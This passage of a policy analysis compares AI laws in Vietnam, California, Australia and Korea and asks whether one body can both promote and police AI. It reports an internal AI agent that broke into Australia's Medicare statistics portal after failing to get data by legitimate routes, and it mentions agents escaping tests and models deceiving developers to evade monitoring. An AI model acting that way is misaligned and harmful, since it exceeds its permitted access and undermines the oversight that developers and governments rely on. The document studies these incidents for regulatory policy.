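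### Vietnam's AI Law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI Law on 10 December 2025, effective 1 March 2026. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on both promotion and safety. The law creates a national AI development fund and provides for shared computing, data, sandboxes and vouchers that help small companies pay for AI services.

It also imposes binding duties on private companies, and this makes it much stricter than Taiwan's Act:

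- Suppliers must classify each system as high, medium or low risk before they put it into use.
- They must notify the ministry about systems in the medium and high classes.
- High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which means a check against technical requirements.
- Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI and mark certain AI-generated content.
- Developers, suppliers and users of AI must respond to serious incidents and report them.

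Vietnam's law includes support for industry that can also improve safety. Small firms can get help with the cost of a conformity assessment, along with free templates and tools, which makes them more likely to complete it. The benefit of a regulatory sandbox for safety is less clear, because the authorities can reduce a participant's duties during a trial.

The law leaves important details to later rules. The prime minister decides which systems are on the high-risk list, and the government sets the procedures and the amounts of the fines. Systems already operating on 1 March 2026 generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027, even though mistakes in these fields can do a lot of harm. The ministry can suspend a system earlier if it poses a risk of serious damage, but only if officials know about the risk.

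Neither Taiwan nor Vietnam uses a compute threshold to identify frontier models. Vietnam's strictest rules would apply to a foreign developer's general-purpose model because of a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, and not because the model could help someone attack a power grid. This gap is understandable in countries whose own companies do not build such models, but Australia's experience shows that a frontier model can cause trouble far from where its developer is based.

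### California: safety duties now, computing when there is money

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its safety duties took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

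A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these, roughly, as risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports in writing, it sends the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers inside their company, according to 김's survey of frontier rules.

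California's SB 53 relies on publicity far more than Korea's Article 32 does. Outsiders can read a developer's published framework, compare it with the company's behaviour and complain. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework. The weakness is that developers write their own frameworks and can make vague promises, which are easier to keep than precise ones.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially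 higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 probably would not require a report if an agent escaped from a test, broke into a company's server and copied some files, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The exception would be if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The break-ins of 2026 were mostly of this unreported type. They were valuable as warnings because they happened before anyone died, but the law's definition leaves out many such incidents.

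The promotional half of SB 53 is a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster meant to give researchers and others computing power that normally only large companies can afford. The statute creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed within the University of California. A report to the legislature, due by 1 January 2027, would describe the cluster, its cost and who should run it. The decision whether to build it would come later.

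The CalCompute section, including this planning work, takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and SB 53 provided no funds. The safety duties had no such condition. Developers pay for their own frameworks and reports, and the state needs relatively few people to receive them, but it would have to buy or rent thousands of chips to provide a computing cluster.

There are also no official figures yet on how developers use the incident reporting channel, because the reports are confidential and the emergency services office does not have to publish anonymous summaries until January 2027. Because of how incidents are defined, few reports would not necessarily mean few escapes.

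### Australia and the Medicare breach

The Australian Government's National AI Plan relied largely on existing laws and institutions. Its section on risks, *Keep Australians safe*, said that the usual crisis arrangements would guide the response to major AI incidents. The government later announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton present these in *AI in Australia's interests* as one framework to "capture the opportunity, share the benefits and keep Australians safe".

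On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

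Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next.

| Stage | Length | What caused the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI did not notice the breach |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell the agency |
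| Email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days | Officials treated the email as an ordinary security report |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then reported a security vulnerability by email to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. The agency did not confirm the flaw until 15 September.

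Voluntary disclosure worked in one sense, because OpenAI told the government about something that officials had apparently missed and offered evidence and a briefing. OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). But the company chose when to write, whom to write to and how to describe the event. The prime minister's department (PM&C) finds in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that both the timing and the method of disclosure were inadequate.

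A legal deadline could have shortened the second stage. If the reporting period had started on 12 August, a notice would have been due by 13 August under Korea's 24-hour rule, 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule (which applies from 2027), 17 August under the EU code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's fifteen-day limit. These dates assume that the breach would have counted as an incident under each set of rules, which is doubtful in California's case.

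No reporting deadline would have shortened the first and longest stage, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A law that only requires a report "within 72 hours of becoming aware" even gives a careless developer a small advantage over one that watches its agents closely. Australia would also need a duty to monitor agents, and a single official contact so that the next warning isn't left in a public inbox.

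### What Australia plans

On 10 November 2026 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the rest of the review, and Prime Minister Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The recommendations are more cautious than the promises of the ministers who announced them. Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, while the ministers promised a regulator that could punish companies that fail to report quickly.

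Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and Reuters, lists six duties under consideration in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security throughout development and use, manage serious risks, notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, and respond to new standards. The security duty could cover the monitoring that failed in June, since it applies during development, where EU law is uncertain. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

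Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, and the new regulator would enforce the duties. The institute belongs to the industry department, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. The EU's unit has 36 people, so staffing is a practical question for a smaller country like Australia.

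The government is also considering a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Such an offence suits AI agents because prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in. It could also make companies less open, since an honest report might become evidence against them. To address this, Recommendation 4 suggests protections for companies that disclose incidents, similar to existing Australian limits on how officials can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. These protections will be hard to draft because they would have to cover the report without excusing the negligence behind the incident.

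The review also recommends that Australia encourage frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work there, "to maximise leverage". Industrial promotion would then support safety, because a developer with offices, staff and data centres in Australia has more to lose by ignoring the regulator than one that only sells access over the internet. But the same investment would also give the company influence over the government, because ministers who had welcomed a new data centre would not want its owner to leave.

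### Whether safety comes second in a shared law

Taiwan best fits the sceptics' expectation that promotion will start before safety duties take effect. Its government could start promoting AI at once, while companies' extra duties depend on rules that ministries still have to write. Vietnam partly fits, because its binding duties apply to new systems but existing ones got up to eighteen more months to comply. California reverses the order. Its safety duties have been in force since January 2026, but its computing plan cannot begin without funding.

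Budgets are a poor way to compare promotion with safety. Companies do most of the work under a safety duty, so it can be effective with little public money, whereas a fund or a computing cluster is useless without it. Public spending on safety matters most when officials have to check what companies tell them. The EU is short of staff to do this checking, even though it has kept safety and promotion in separate laws.

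The number of companies affected seems to explain the delays somewhat better. The EU postponed the duties that apply to thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers, but kept to its timetable for a small number of model developers, most of them foreign. Vietnam also gave extra time to organisations that already use AI. Politicians hear from far more local companies about rules for ordinary uses than about rules for frontier models. Korea is an exception because it has treated frontier developers as leniently as everyone else, perhaps in the hope that its own companies will develop frontier models.

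These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of putting both aims in one law. Taiwan and Vietnam may have left out frontier duties because they have no frontier developers, regardless of what else their laws contain. Australia has no frontier developers either, but it now plans some of the stricter rules, within a framework that also promotes AI. It changed course because an agent broke into a government website and the developer took at least 29 days to disclose it.

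## Whether one body should both promote and police AI

Australia plans to have a new regulator enforce its frontier AI rules. Korea and Vietnam have left enforcement with ministries that also promote the industry. Such a ministry has a dual mandate because it is responsible for both the industry's growth and its safety.

A dual mandate is different from both regulatory capture and a lack of resources. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. It can happen even to a body whose only task is safety, for instance if its officials hope to work for an AI company later. As for resources, the EU's small unit for evaluating models would still be short of staff however the Commission divided its own work.

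A regulator does not have a dual mandate just because it has to weigh costs. Britain's medicines regulator must consider economic growth, but few people would blame it if the drug industry shrank, whereas they would blame Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) if investment in Korean AI collapsed.

### Why the easily measured task wins

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model what happens when someone has two tasks and only one is easy to measure. They start from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure.

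In the model, an employer pays a worker partly according to measured results. For a single task, the two of them together gain

benefit of the work − cost of the effort − ½ r α² σ²

where α is how strongly pay depends on the measured result, σ² is how much luck affects the measurement, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. The last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend on luck. It is large for a task that is hard to measure, so the employer should reward that task only weakly. But if the employer then rewards the other task strongly, the worker will spend more time on that one. The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks very well.

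Suppose an official in an AI ministry has ten units of effort to divide between winning investment (p) and preventing accidents (s). The public gains 24p − p² points from investment and 32s − s² points from prevented accidents. Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort achieves a little less than the one before. The public gains most when the official puts three units into investment and seven into safety.

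The official cares about the public's gain as much as the public does. But each unit spent on investment also earns b points of credit with the minister, who can count new data centres but not accidents that never happened. The official therefore maximises

24p − p² + 32s − s² + b × p, with s = 10 − p

and the answer is p = 3 + b/4.

| Credit per unit of investment work (b) | Effort on investment | Effort on safety | Gain from investment | Gain from safety | Total for the public |
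|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 63 | 175 | 238 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 135 | 230 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 | 119 | 87 | 206 |
| 28 | 10 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

These invented numbers show how the problem can stay hidden. The official has taken no bribe and wants no job in industry. A minister who looks only at investment sees the gain more than double, from 63 to 140 points, while the public loses 98 points overall.

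Giving equal credit for safety work would bring back the original split, but the minister would need a way to measure that work. Accident counts are a poor measure because serious accidents are rare and depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and harder-to-measure tasks in another. One official would then have three units of effort for investment and a second official would have seven for safety, and neither could move effort to the other task. Somebody would still have to choose the division, but parliament could do that openly when it sets the budgets.

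### When goals conflict

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the model to American government agencies. He expects an agency to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with its other goals, even if the agency has not been captured. The problem mostly disappears if the goals support each other.

A dual mandate should do little harm where safety rules help the industry, as supporters of combined AI laws expect them to. An official who wants more hospitals to buy diagnostic software, for example, also has a reason to check that it works. The mandate does harm when safety delays a product or costs a company money.

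Governments have cruder ways than wages to reward and punish agencies. Biber's examples are unpleasant hearings, budget cuts and changes to an agency's powers. He also considers the possibility that politicians are getting what they want. The US Forest Service had to protect wildlife as well as produce timber, but for decades it favoured timber, partly because of its foresters' habits and partly because Congress kept asking for more timber sales. If Korea's president and parliament prefer light enforcement of the AI Basic Act, MSIT is doing as they wish, and a new regulator whose head the same president appoints might not be much stricter.

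### Four industries that separated the roles

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained through the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a disaster, according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012). In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

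In 1979, five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, much of whose staff had come from the old agency. Operator training and emergency planning improved after the accident. In 2024 Congress moved the regulator back toward promotion by telling it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

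**Aviation in the United States.** In 1996 Congress changed the wording of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) duties but did not split the agency. That May a ValuJet airliner had caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA's failure to require fire protection in that type of cargo hold. They did not list the FAA's double role of promoting and regulating aviation as a cause, but the transport secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to make safety the agency's one primary mission.

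The change was partial. A later version of the law, quoted by Biber, still told the agency's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and in 2009 Biber counted the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals. Fatal crashes of American airliners became much rarer in the two decades after the change, though better aircraft, training and sharing of safety data probably did more than the new wording. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that the FAA had left too much of the safety checking to Boeing.

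**Offshore oil in the United States.** The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a spill of about 4.9 million barrels. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts that the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, decided about a month later to break up MMS, saying that it had conflicting missions. He made that decision before the presidential commission reported in January 2011. The commission blamed the pull of oil revenue, but also a shortage of money, training and technical skill.

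By October 2011, three bodies had replaced MMS. The most useful early reforms were stricter rules on well design and safety management, which came in October 2010, a year before the government formally separated safety from leasing. In 2016, Congress's auditors found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight, even after a further restructuring of its own.

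**Nuclear power in Japan.** The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant, so it found regulatory capture as well as a ministry that both promoted and policed the industry.

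In August 2011 the government announced a plan to move the regulator to the environment ministry, Carrigan reports. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is a commission with more independence than an ordinary part of that ministry. It set stricter standards in 2013 and made every reactor pass a new review before restarting. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This is the best evidence from the four cases that separation can change a decision. The separation was also expensive, because reactors stood idle for years while Japan imported more fuel.

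However, Japan did more than reorganise its regulator. The new authority had new standards and a duty to apply them to old plants, and the public had just seen a disaster. Some of this was also true in the American offshore case, with weaker results. Reorganisation alone seems to do little when the same staff keep applying the same rules.

### Carrigan's evidence

Four famous cases can mislead, because people rarely study an agency's structure unless there has been a disaster. From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office scored government programmes from 0 to 100 on how far they had met their goals. Carrigan used these scores to study 144 American federal agencies. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.90, and the 106 others averaged 56.94.

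If the two groups were alike, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The difference was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for agencies' budgets and political leanings. According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book, mixed agencies also did 32 per cent worse than agencies that only regulate, though there are few of the latter.

In the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored practically the same as the others (49.00 and 48.23), which doesn't fit the multitask model very well. If promotion drew effort away from safety, the regulatory programmes should have done worse. Perhaps a double role confuses everybody in the agency. The scores may also have failed to capture the neglect, since they measured progress towards stated goals and the neglected work is by definition hard to measure. They also had a political slant, as agencies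 with a more conservative reputation did noticeably better under a Republican White House.

A later study by Carrigan, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position became unsure of their agency's priorities. A ministry could therefore fund AI courses at universities and regulate frontier developers without much trouble, but it would face this problem if it also funded the developers.

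Separation also has drawbacks. The US Federal Reserve both sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the financial crisis, its critics wanted to take away its supervisory role. Its current and former chairmen replied that supervising banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy and emergency lending. Congress let it keep the role.

An AI ministry that supports developers also gets information useful for regulating them. If MSIT gives a developer time on a public computing cluster, it knows roughly how many operations the developer has used and can compare that figure with Korea's 10²⁶ threshold. A separate regulator would have to ask the developer, or ask MSIT, which might not answer promptly.

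Carrigan also thinks people blamed the double role too much for the oil spill. Congress had wanted more leasing and revenue for years. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post by a political scientist, goes further and argues that in speeding up BP's permit, MMS did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), however, called the criticism of MMS for failing to rein in BP "much deserved". The two views are compatible, because an agency can deserve blame for doing what politicians wanted. But splitting such an agency will not help much unless the politicians also change their minds.

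### Who controls the AI bodies

Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have each set up an AI safety institute that can test models but cannot punish a company. Korea's is inside ETRI, a state electronics and telecommunications research institute that MSIT oversees. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry. The British institute, UK AISI, is part of the technology department.

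| Body | Who appoints its head | Where its money comes from | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: MSIT | The president | National budget | The president; courts, on its orders to companies |
| Korea: AI safety institute | Its host institute, under MSIT | Mainly MSIT | MSIT, which decides whether to act on its findings |
| Japan: AI Strategy Headquarters | The prime minister chairs it | National budget, through the Cabinet Office | The cabinet, which has the same members |
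| Japan: AI safety institute | Its host agency, under the economy ministry | National budget, through several ministries | The ministries that use its results |
| United Kingdom: technology department | The prime minister | National budget | The prime minister; the Treasury, on spending |
| United Kingdom: UK AISI | The technology department | The technology department | Ministers, on its priorities |

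All three institutes depend on a part of government that also wants the AI industry to grow. This matters less for the tests, which specialists carry out, than for what happens to the results. A minister can leave a worrying finding unpublished or move staff to another subject. British ministers changed UK AISI's name and focus without needing a vote in parliament. The dependence can also help, as when Andy Burnham had the institute publish its warnings.

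Korea has the clearest dual mandate. MSIT can order a developer to fix a breach, and it also runs a project that selects and supports companies to develop a Korean frontier model. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports growing questions about how well the project evaluates its models and whether they can compete with the world's best. If one of the selected companies trained a model that falls under Article 32 and submitted no risk assessment, MSIT would have to issue an order that might delay the model. A delay would make MSIT's own project look worse. In Carrigan's 2018 study, this combination of supporting and restraining the same target did the most harm.

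Japan doesn't have a full dual mandate yet, since no body enforces its AI Promotion Act. But the second AI Basic Plan puts the Cabinet Office in charge of strengthening the safety institute and of much of the work to promote AI, including hiring top researchers and supporting industry-specific AI. The planned amendment to the Act would let officials give companies orders. If parliament gives that power to the Cabinet Office too, one body will both promote and police AI, as one ministry did with nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

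### A committee with a new name

In 2025 the Korean government renamed its National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee. Min calls the committee the law's central oversight body and sees the new name as evidence of a shift from oversight to economic growth.

The committee's new name fits Min's argument but is weak evidence for it. The committee coordinates policy, as its old version did. MSIT holds the enforcement powers, which the renaming did not affect.

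Its leadership and its work are better evidence. Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair since August 2026, used to run the AI research centre of Naver Cloud, a large Korean technology company. At his first press conference, he promised to "remove obstacles facing the industry", including slow permits for data centres. An industry background is common in such posts and gives Ha useful knowledge, but nobody of the same rank has the job of arguing for safety.

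The committee also deals with regulation. In November it decided how ministries should legislate, but 조벼리 reports that this meeting was its first full one in more than eight months. A body that meets so rarely is unlikely to be supervising anyone closely.

### Five remedies

Parliament could take enforcement away from the ministry and give it to a **separate regulator**. In the case of the missing risk assessment, the regulator could issue the order without harming a project of its own. But a new regulator would take money and time to set up. Japan took eighteen months to open its new nuclear authority, even after a catastrophe. Few people can test frontier models, and the regulator would compete for them with the safety institute and the companies. Some conflicts would also move elsewhere. Biber points out that separate agencies need a coordinator, who then faces the same conflicting goals.

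A cheaper version is a separate unit with its own budget inside the existing body. When Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising its banks, it moved consumer protection to a new bureau that formally belongs to the Fed but has its own head, whom the president appoints. Just over a year after its creation, the bureau had a budget of $356 million. Korea could treat its AI safety institute similarly, with a director on a fixed term, multi-year funding and the power to issue corrective orders. Without a protected budget, the unit would have little independence. It would keep access to what the ministry knows about developers, but it would still be exposed to political pressure, as the American bureau was when members of Congress repeatedly tried to weaken or abolish it.

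A **duty to publish reasons** leaves an agency's powers unchanged but makes neglect easier to see. Since 1970 American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and by 2002 they were writing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber finds that the duty changed decisions mainly where outsiders sued or put pressure on the agency. Otherwise officials could write the document and still go ahead with the project.

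The duty works better if another public body has a right to comment. Biber describes a study by the legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman of the federal commission that licenses hydropower dams, which had long focused mostly on approving dams quickly. In 1986 Congress required the commission to take the views of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. It then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, especially as those agencies became more involved. The commission could still have ignored them, and agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other in public. Korea's human rights commission might be less reluctant, since it has already criticised the wording of the AI decree. The law could require MSIT to answer its comments in writing. It could also require MSIT to publish how many developers have filed under Article 32 and why it decided not to investigate a reported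 danger, neither of which the public currently knows.

A **safety-first clause** would settle which aim takes priority when safety costs the industry money, a question Article 1 of Korea's Act leaves open. Such a clause costs little to add and helps an official who wants to resist a minister, but it doesn't define how much safety is enough. Biber notes that American law puts conservation ahead of recreation in the national parks, yet park officials still have to decide how many roads and hotels are too many. The FAA had a safety-first clause when it relied on Boeing's safety checks. The clause has more force if people outside the government can sue to enforce it, though lawsuits are slow and expensive.

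An **outside audit** would address the measurement problem directly. Auditors could pick ten risk assessments at random, have specialists repeat some of the tests, and report to parliament how often the ministry had missed a serious fault. In the example with ten units of effort, the minister would then have a reason to give credit for safety work. However, the audit would come after the decisions. It would also have to examine the quality of the work, because if it only counted inspections, officials would carry out many short ones.

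| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator | Who decides | Slow to set up; loses some information |
| Separate unit with its own budget | Who decides, within the same body | Ministers or parliament can weaken it |
| Duty to publish reasons | What outsiders can see | Officials can publish reasons and carry on |
| Safety-first clause | Which aim wins a conflict | Does not say how much safety is enough |
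| Outside audit | How well anyone can measure safety work | Arrives after the decision |

A complete split of MSIT would be excessive, since most of its work for the AI industry has little to do with the few companies that might train a frontier model. Carrigan's later results suggest a narrower split. MSIT could keep supporting developers, advising small firms and enforcing the labelling rules, while a protected unit or a small regulator took over the power to investigate and give orders under Article 32. The new body would need a right to see MSIT's computing records, because otherwise it would lose the best independent evidence of how large a model is.

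## Do promotional mandates weaken enforcement? The argument premise by premise

Moving the frontier powers out of Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) would help only if the ministry's promotional work makes it a weaker enforcer. The dilution claim is that attaching promotional goals to a safety law does weaken its enforcement. It has five premises:

1. Officials can choose how widely the safety duties apply, when enforcement starts and how to punish a breach.
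2. In some of these choices, protecting people costs the industry time or money.
3. Promotion has clearer results than safety and better-organised supporters.
4. Officials therefore tend to use their discretion in favour of promotion.
5. People therefore end up with less protection than under the realistic alternative.

Korea is the best place to test the claim, because it has both binding duties and a ministry with a dual mandate.

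### How much officials can decide

The first premise is hard to deny in Korea, where the minister used discretion to defer investigations without a vote in parliament. Officials who enforce a pure safety law also have discretion: a prosecutor chooses which cases to bring, and the EU's AI Office chose which companies to question first. Discretion alone can't explain weak enforcement, but some laws leave officials much more of it than others. For example, MSIT can extend its own grace period, but the European Commission could not.

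Companies sometimes want officials to have less discretion. In October 2025 the software association BSA (2025) asked Korea to define high-impact AI in the Act itself, and to set out there how duties are divided between developers and the companies that deploy their systems. An American trade body, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wanted the three conditions for the frontier duty moved from guidelines into the decree, which now contains them. A strict official may replace a lenient one, so a company planning years ahead has reason to prefer a rule written into law.

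### Trust as a route to adoption

Supporters of combined laws dispute the second premise because they expect safety rules to build trust and so speed up adoption. *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026) describes a Korean version of this argument, in which the country cannot risk slowing down, but the ability to test and control AI may become a new basis for competition. A Korean company that could show its agents were safe might win customers from a faster but less reliable rival.

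The survey evidence is mixed. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, which fits the trust argument. But 66 per cent used AI regularly and only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. In Japan, hardly any non-users gave safety as their reason for not using AI.

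Companies may be more cautious buyers, since a hospital, for example, can be sued over a bad purchase. The Korean government is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport, according to *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (서울신문, 2026). The government aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. Clearer guidelines could well increase sales, but the increase would come from clarity rather than strictness, since a clear rule can be lenient. Sales figures from before and after an authority started enforcing a safety rule would be better evidence, but there don't seem to be any for AI yet.

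Even if the trust argument is right, individual companies may resist the rules. Suppose ten companies sell diagnostic software, and a safety check costs each of them $1 million. Skipping it raises the chance of a serious accident by ten percentage points, and an accident would frighten hospitals enough that each of the ten companies would lose $3 million in sales. A company that skips the check saves $1 million and adds only $300,000 to its own expected losses, but it adds $3 million to the expected losses of the industry as a whole. A ministry that wanted the whole industry to grow would enforce the check against all ten.

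The need for customers' trust is a reason to enforce a safety law as well as pass it, because customers learn little from a rule that nobody checks.

The conflict over frontier models may also be smaller than the grace period suggests. In its comments on the draft decree, the computer industry association CCIA (2025) called the frontier requirements "themselves not onerous" and in line with what the industry already did voluntarily. But it asked for at least six months without enforcement, and preferably a year, and wanted to remove or greatly narrow the duty to post online the risk measures for high-impact AI. Companies seem to mind deadlines, publicity and punishment more than the safety work. The second premise still holds, since it requires a conflict in only some of the choices.

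### Budgets and lobbying

The multitask model explains why a minister might reward a new data centre more readily than the prevention of an accident. MSIT's 2027 budget plan suggests how funding for promotion and safety compares. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures that 이주희, a Democratic Party member of parliament, obtained from the ministry.

| | AI performance and infrastructure | AI safety and trust |
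|---|---|---|
| Planned budget for 2027 | 6.149 trillion won (about $4.1 billion) | 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) |
| Share of MSIT's budget | 65.2% | 0.3% |
| Growth over 2026 | 116% | 36% |

The first budget is 224 times the second. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1, and in 2023 the ministry had no budget classified as safety and trust.

The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because processors are expensive. One project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the ratio would be about 84 to 1. The safety budget also covers testing, deepfakes and ethics, so it is a poor measure of how many officials could investigate a breach. The growth rates are more informative. The ministry is increasing both budgets, but it is increasing the promotional one much faster.

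Industry also has the time and staff to repeat its requests. Representatives of OpenAI, Google and BSA met the ministry to ask for flexible rules, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea faces industry pushback on AI Basic Act*. In December 2025, BSA (2025) urged MSIT to suspend the obligations on businesses. Ten months later, the cloud company AWS described Korea's first year, which emphasized guidance over punishment, as a reference for regulators elsewhere (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells computing to AI companies, so its approval is not evidence that the approach protects people.

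Safety has organised supporters too. The press reported 이주희's figures amid calls for more safety spending, civil society has its own division in the ministry's reform group, and several of the amendment bills that 안 describes would make the Act stricter. A scandal can also change politicians' priorities quickly, as the Medicare breach did in Australia. The third premise is therefore mostly right in ordinary times but can fail after an accident, though an authority that becomes strict only then acts too late to protect the first victims.

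### What MSIT did with its discretion

If the fourth premise is right, MSIT would mostly side with industry. CCIA's October 2025 comments allow a rough check, because they list what a well-organised lobby wanted before the ministry completed the decree.

| CCIA's request | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No enforcement for at least six months, preferably a year | Granted: at least a year |
| All three conditions for the frontier duty in the decree | Granted |
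| No compute threshold | Refused: the threshold is 10²⁶ operations |
| Little or no public posting of risk measures for high-impact AI | Refused: companies must post the main parts |

MSIT imposed two duties that a ministry concerned only with the industry would not have imposed. CCIA complained that one of them, the posting duty, went beyond what the Act required. If so, MSIT used its discretion to add a protection that parliament had not asked for. The other duty, set out in MSIT's guidelines, requires frontier developers to reassess their risks every quarter.

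MSIT was thus firmer about companies' duties than about the consequences of breaching them. This pattern is consistent with the dilution claim, because a ministry loses little by writing demanding duties that it does not enforce. The claim would be harder to defend if MSIT started enforcing the same duties strictly in 2027.

The ministry's September draft had already mentioned a possible grace period, and Korean start-ups wanted one too, so the table doesn't show that the ministry granted anything because CCIA asked.

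### Rival explanations

Many authorities begin enforcing a new law by giving advice, whatever their other duties. According to Lee, Korea chose a grace period partly because even the EU, with a longer timetable, had run into delays. Korea was also responding to demands for more time, including one lawmaker's proposal to postpone the Act until January 2029. The law's newness is a reasonable explanation for the grace period in 2026, but it would become a poor one if the ministry completed its overdue notices and still extended the period for everyone.

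A shortage of frontier developers could also explain the lack of orders under Article 32. Suppose five developers have the duty and an active regulator would open a case against each with a 10 per cent chance a year. The chance of a year without any case is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so even an active regulator would have more quiet years than busy ones. One year without a reported order is therefore weak evidence of leniency, although the announced deferral of investigations is strong evidence of it.

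The dilution claim doesn't easily explain why MSIT was lenient toward frontier developers, most of which are foreign. CCIA complained that the compute threshold would mainly affect American developers while leaving out their Korean and Chinese competitors. If MSIT wanted only to help Korean companies, it could have enforced Article 32 vigorously and given Korean start-ups a one-year grace period. It may have been lenient because it hopes that Korean companies will soon reach the frontier, or because it wants foreign developers to invest. Both motives are promotional, but MSIT may also have feared that foreign developers would withhold their models or that the United States would retaliate.

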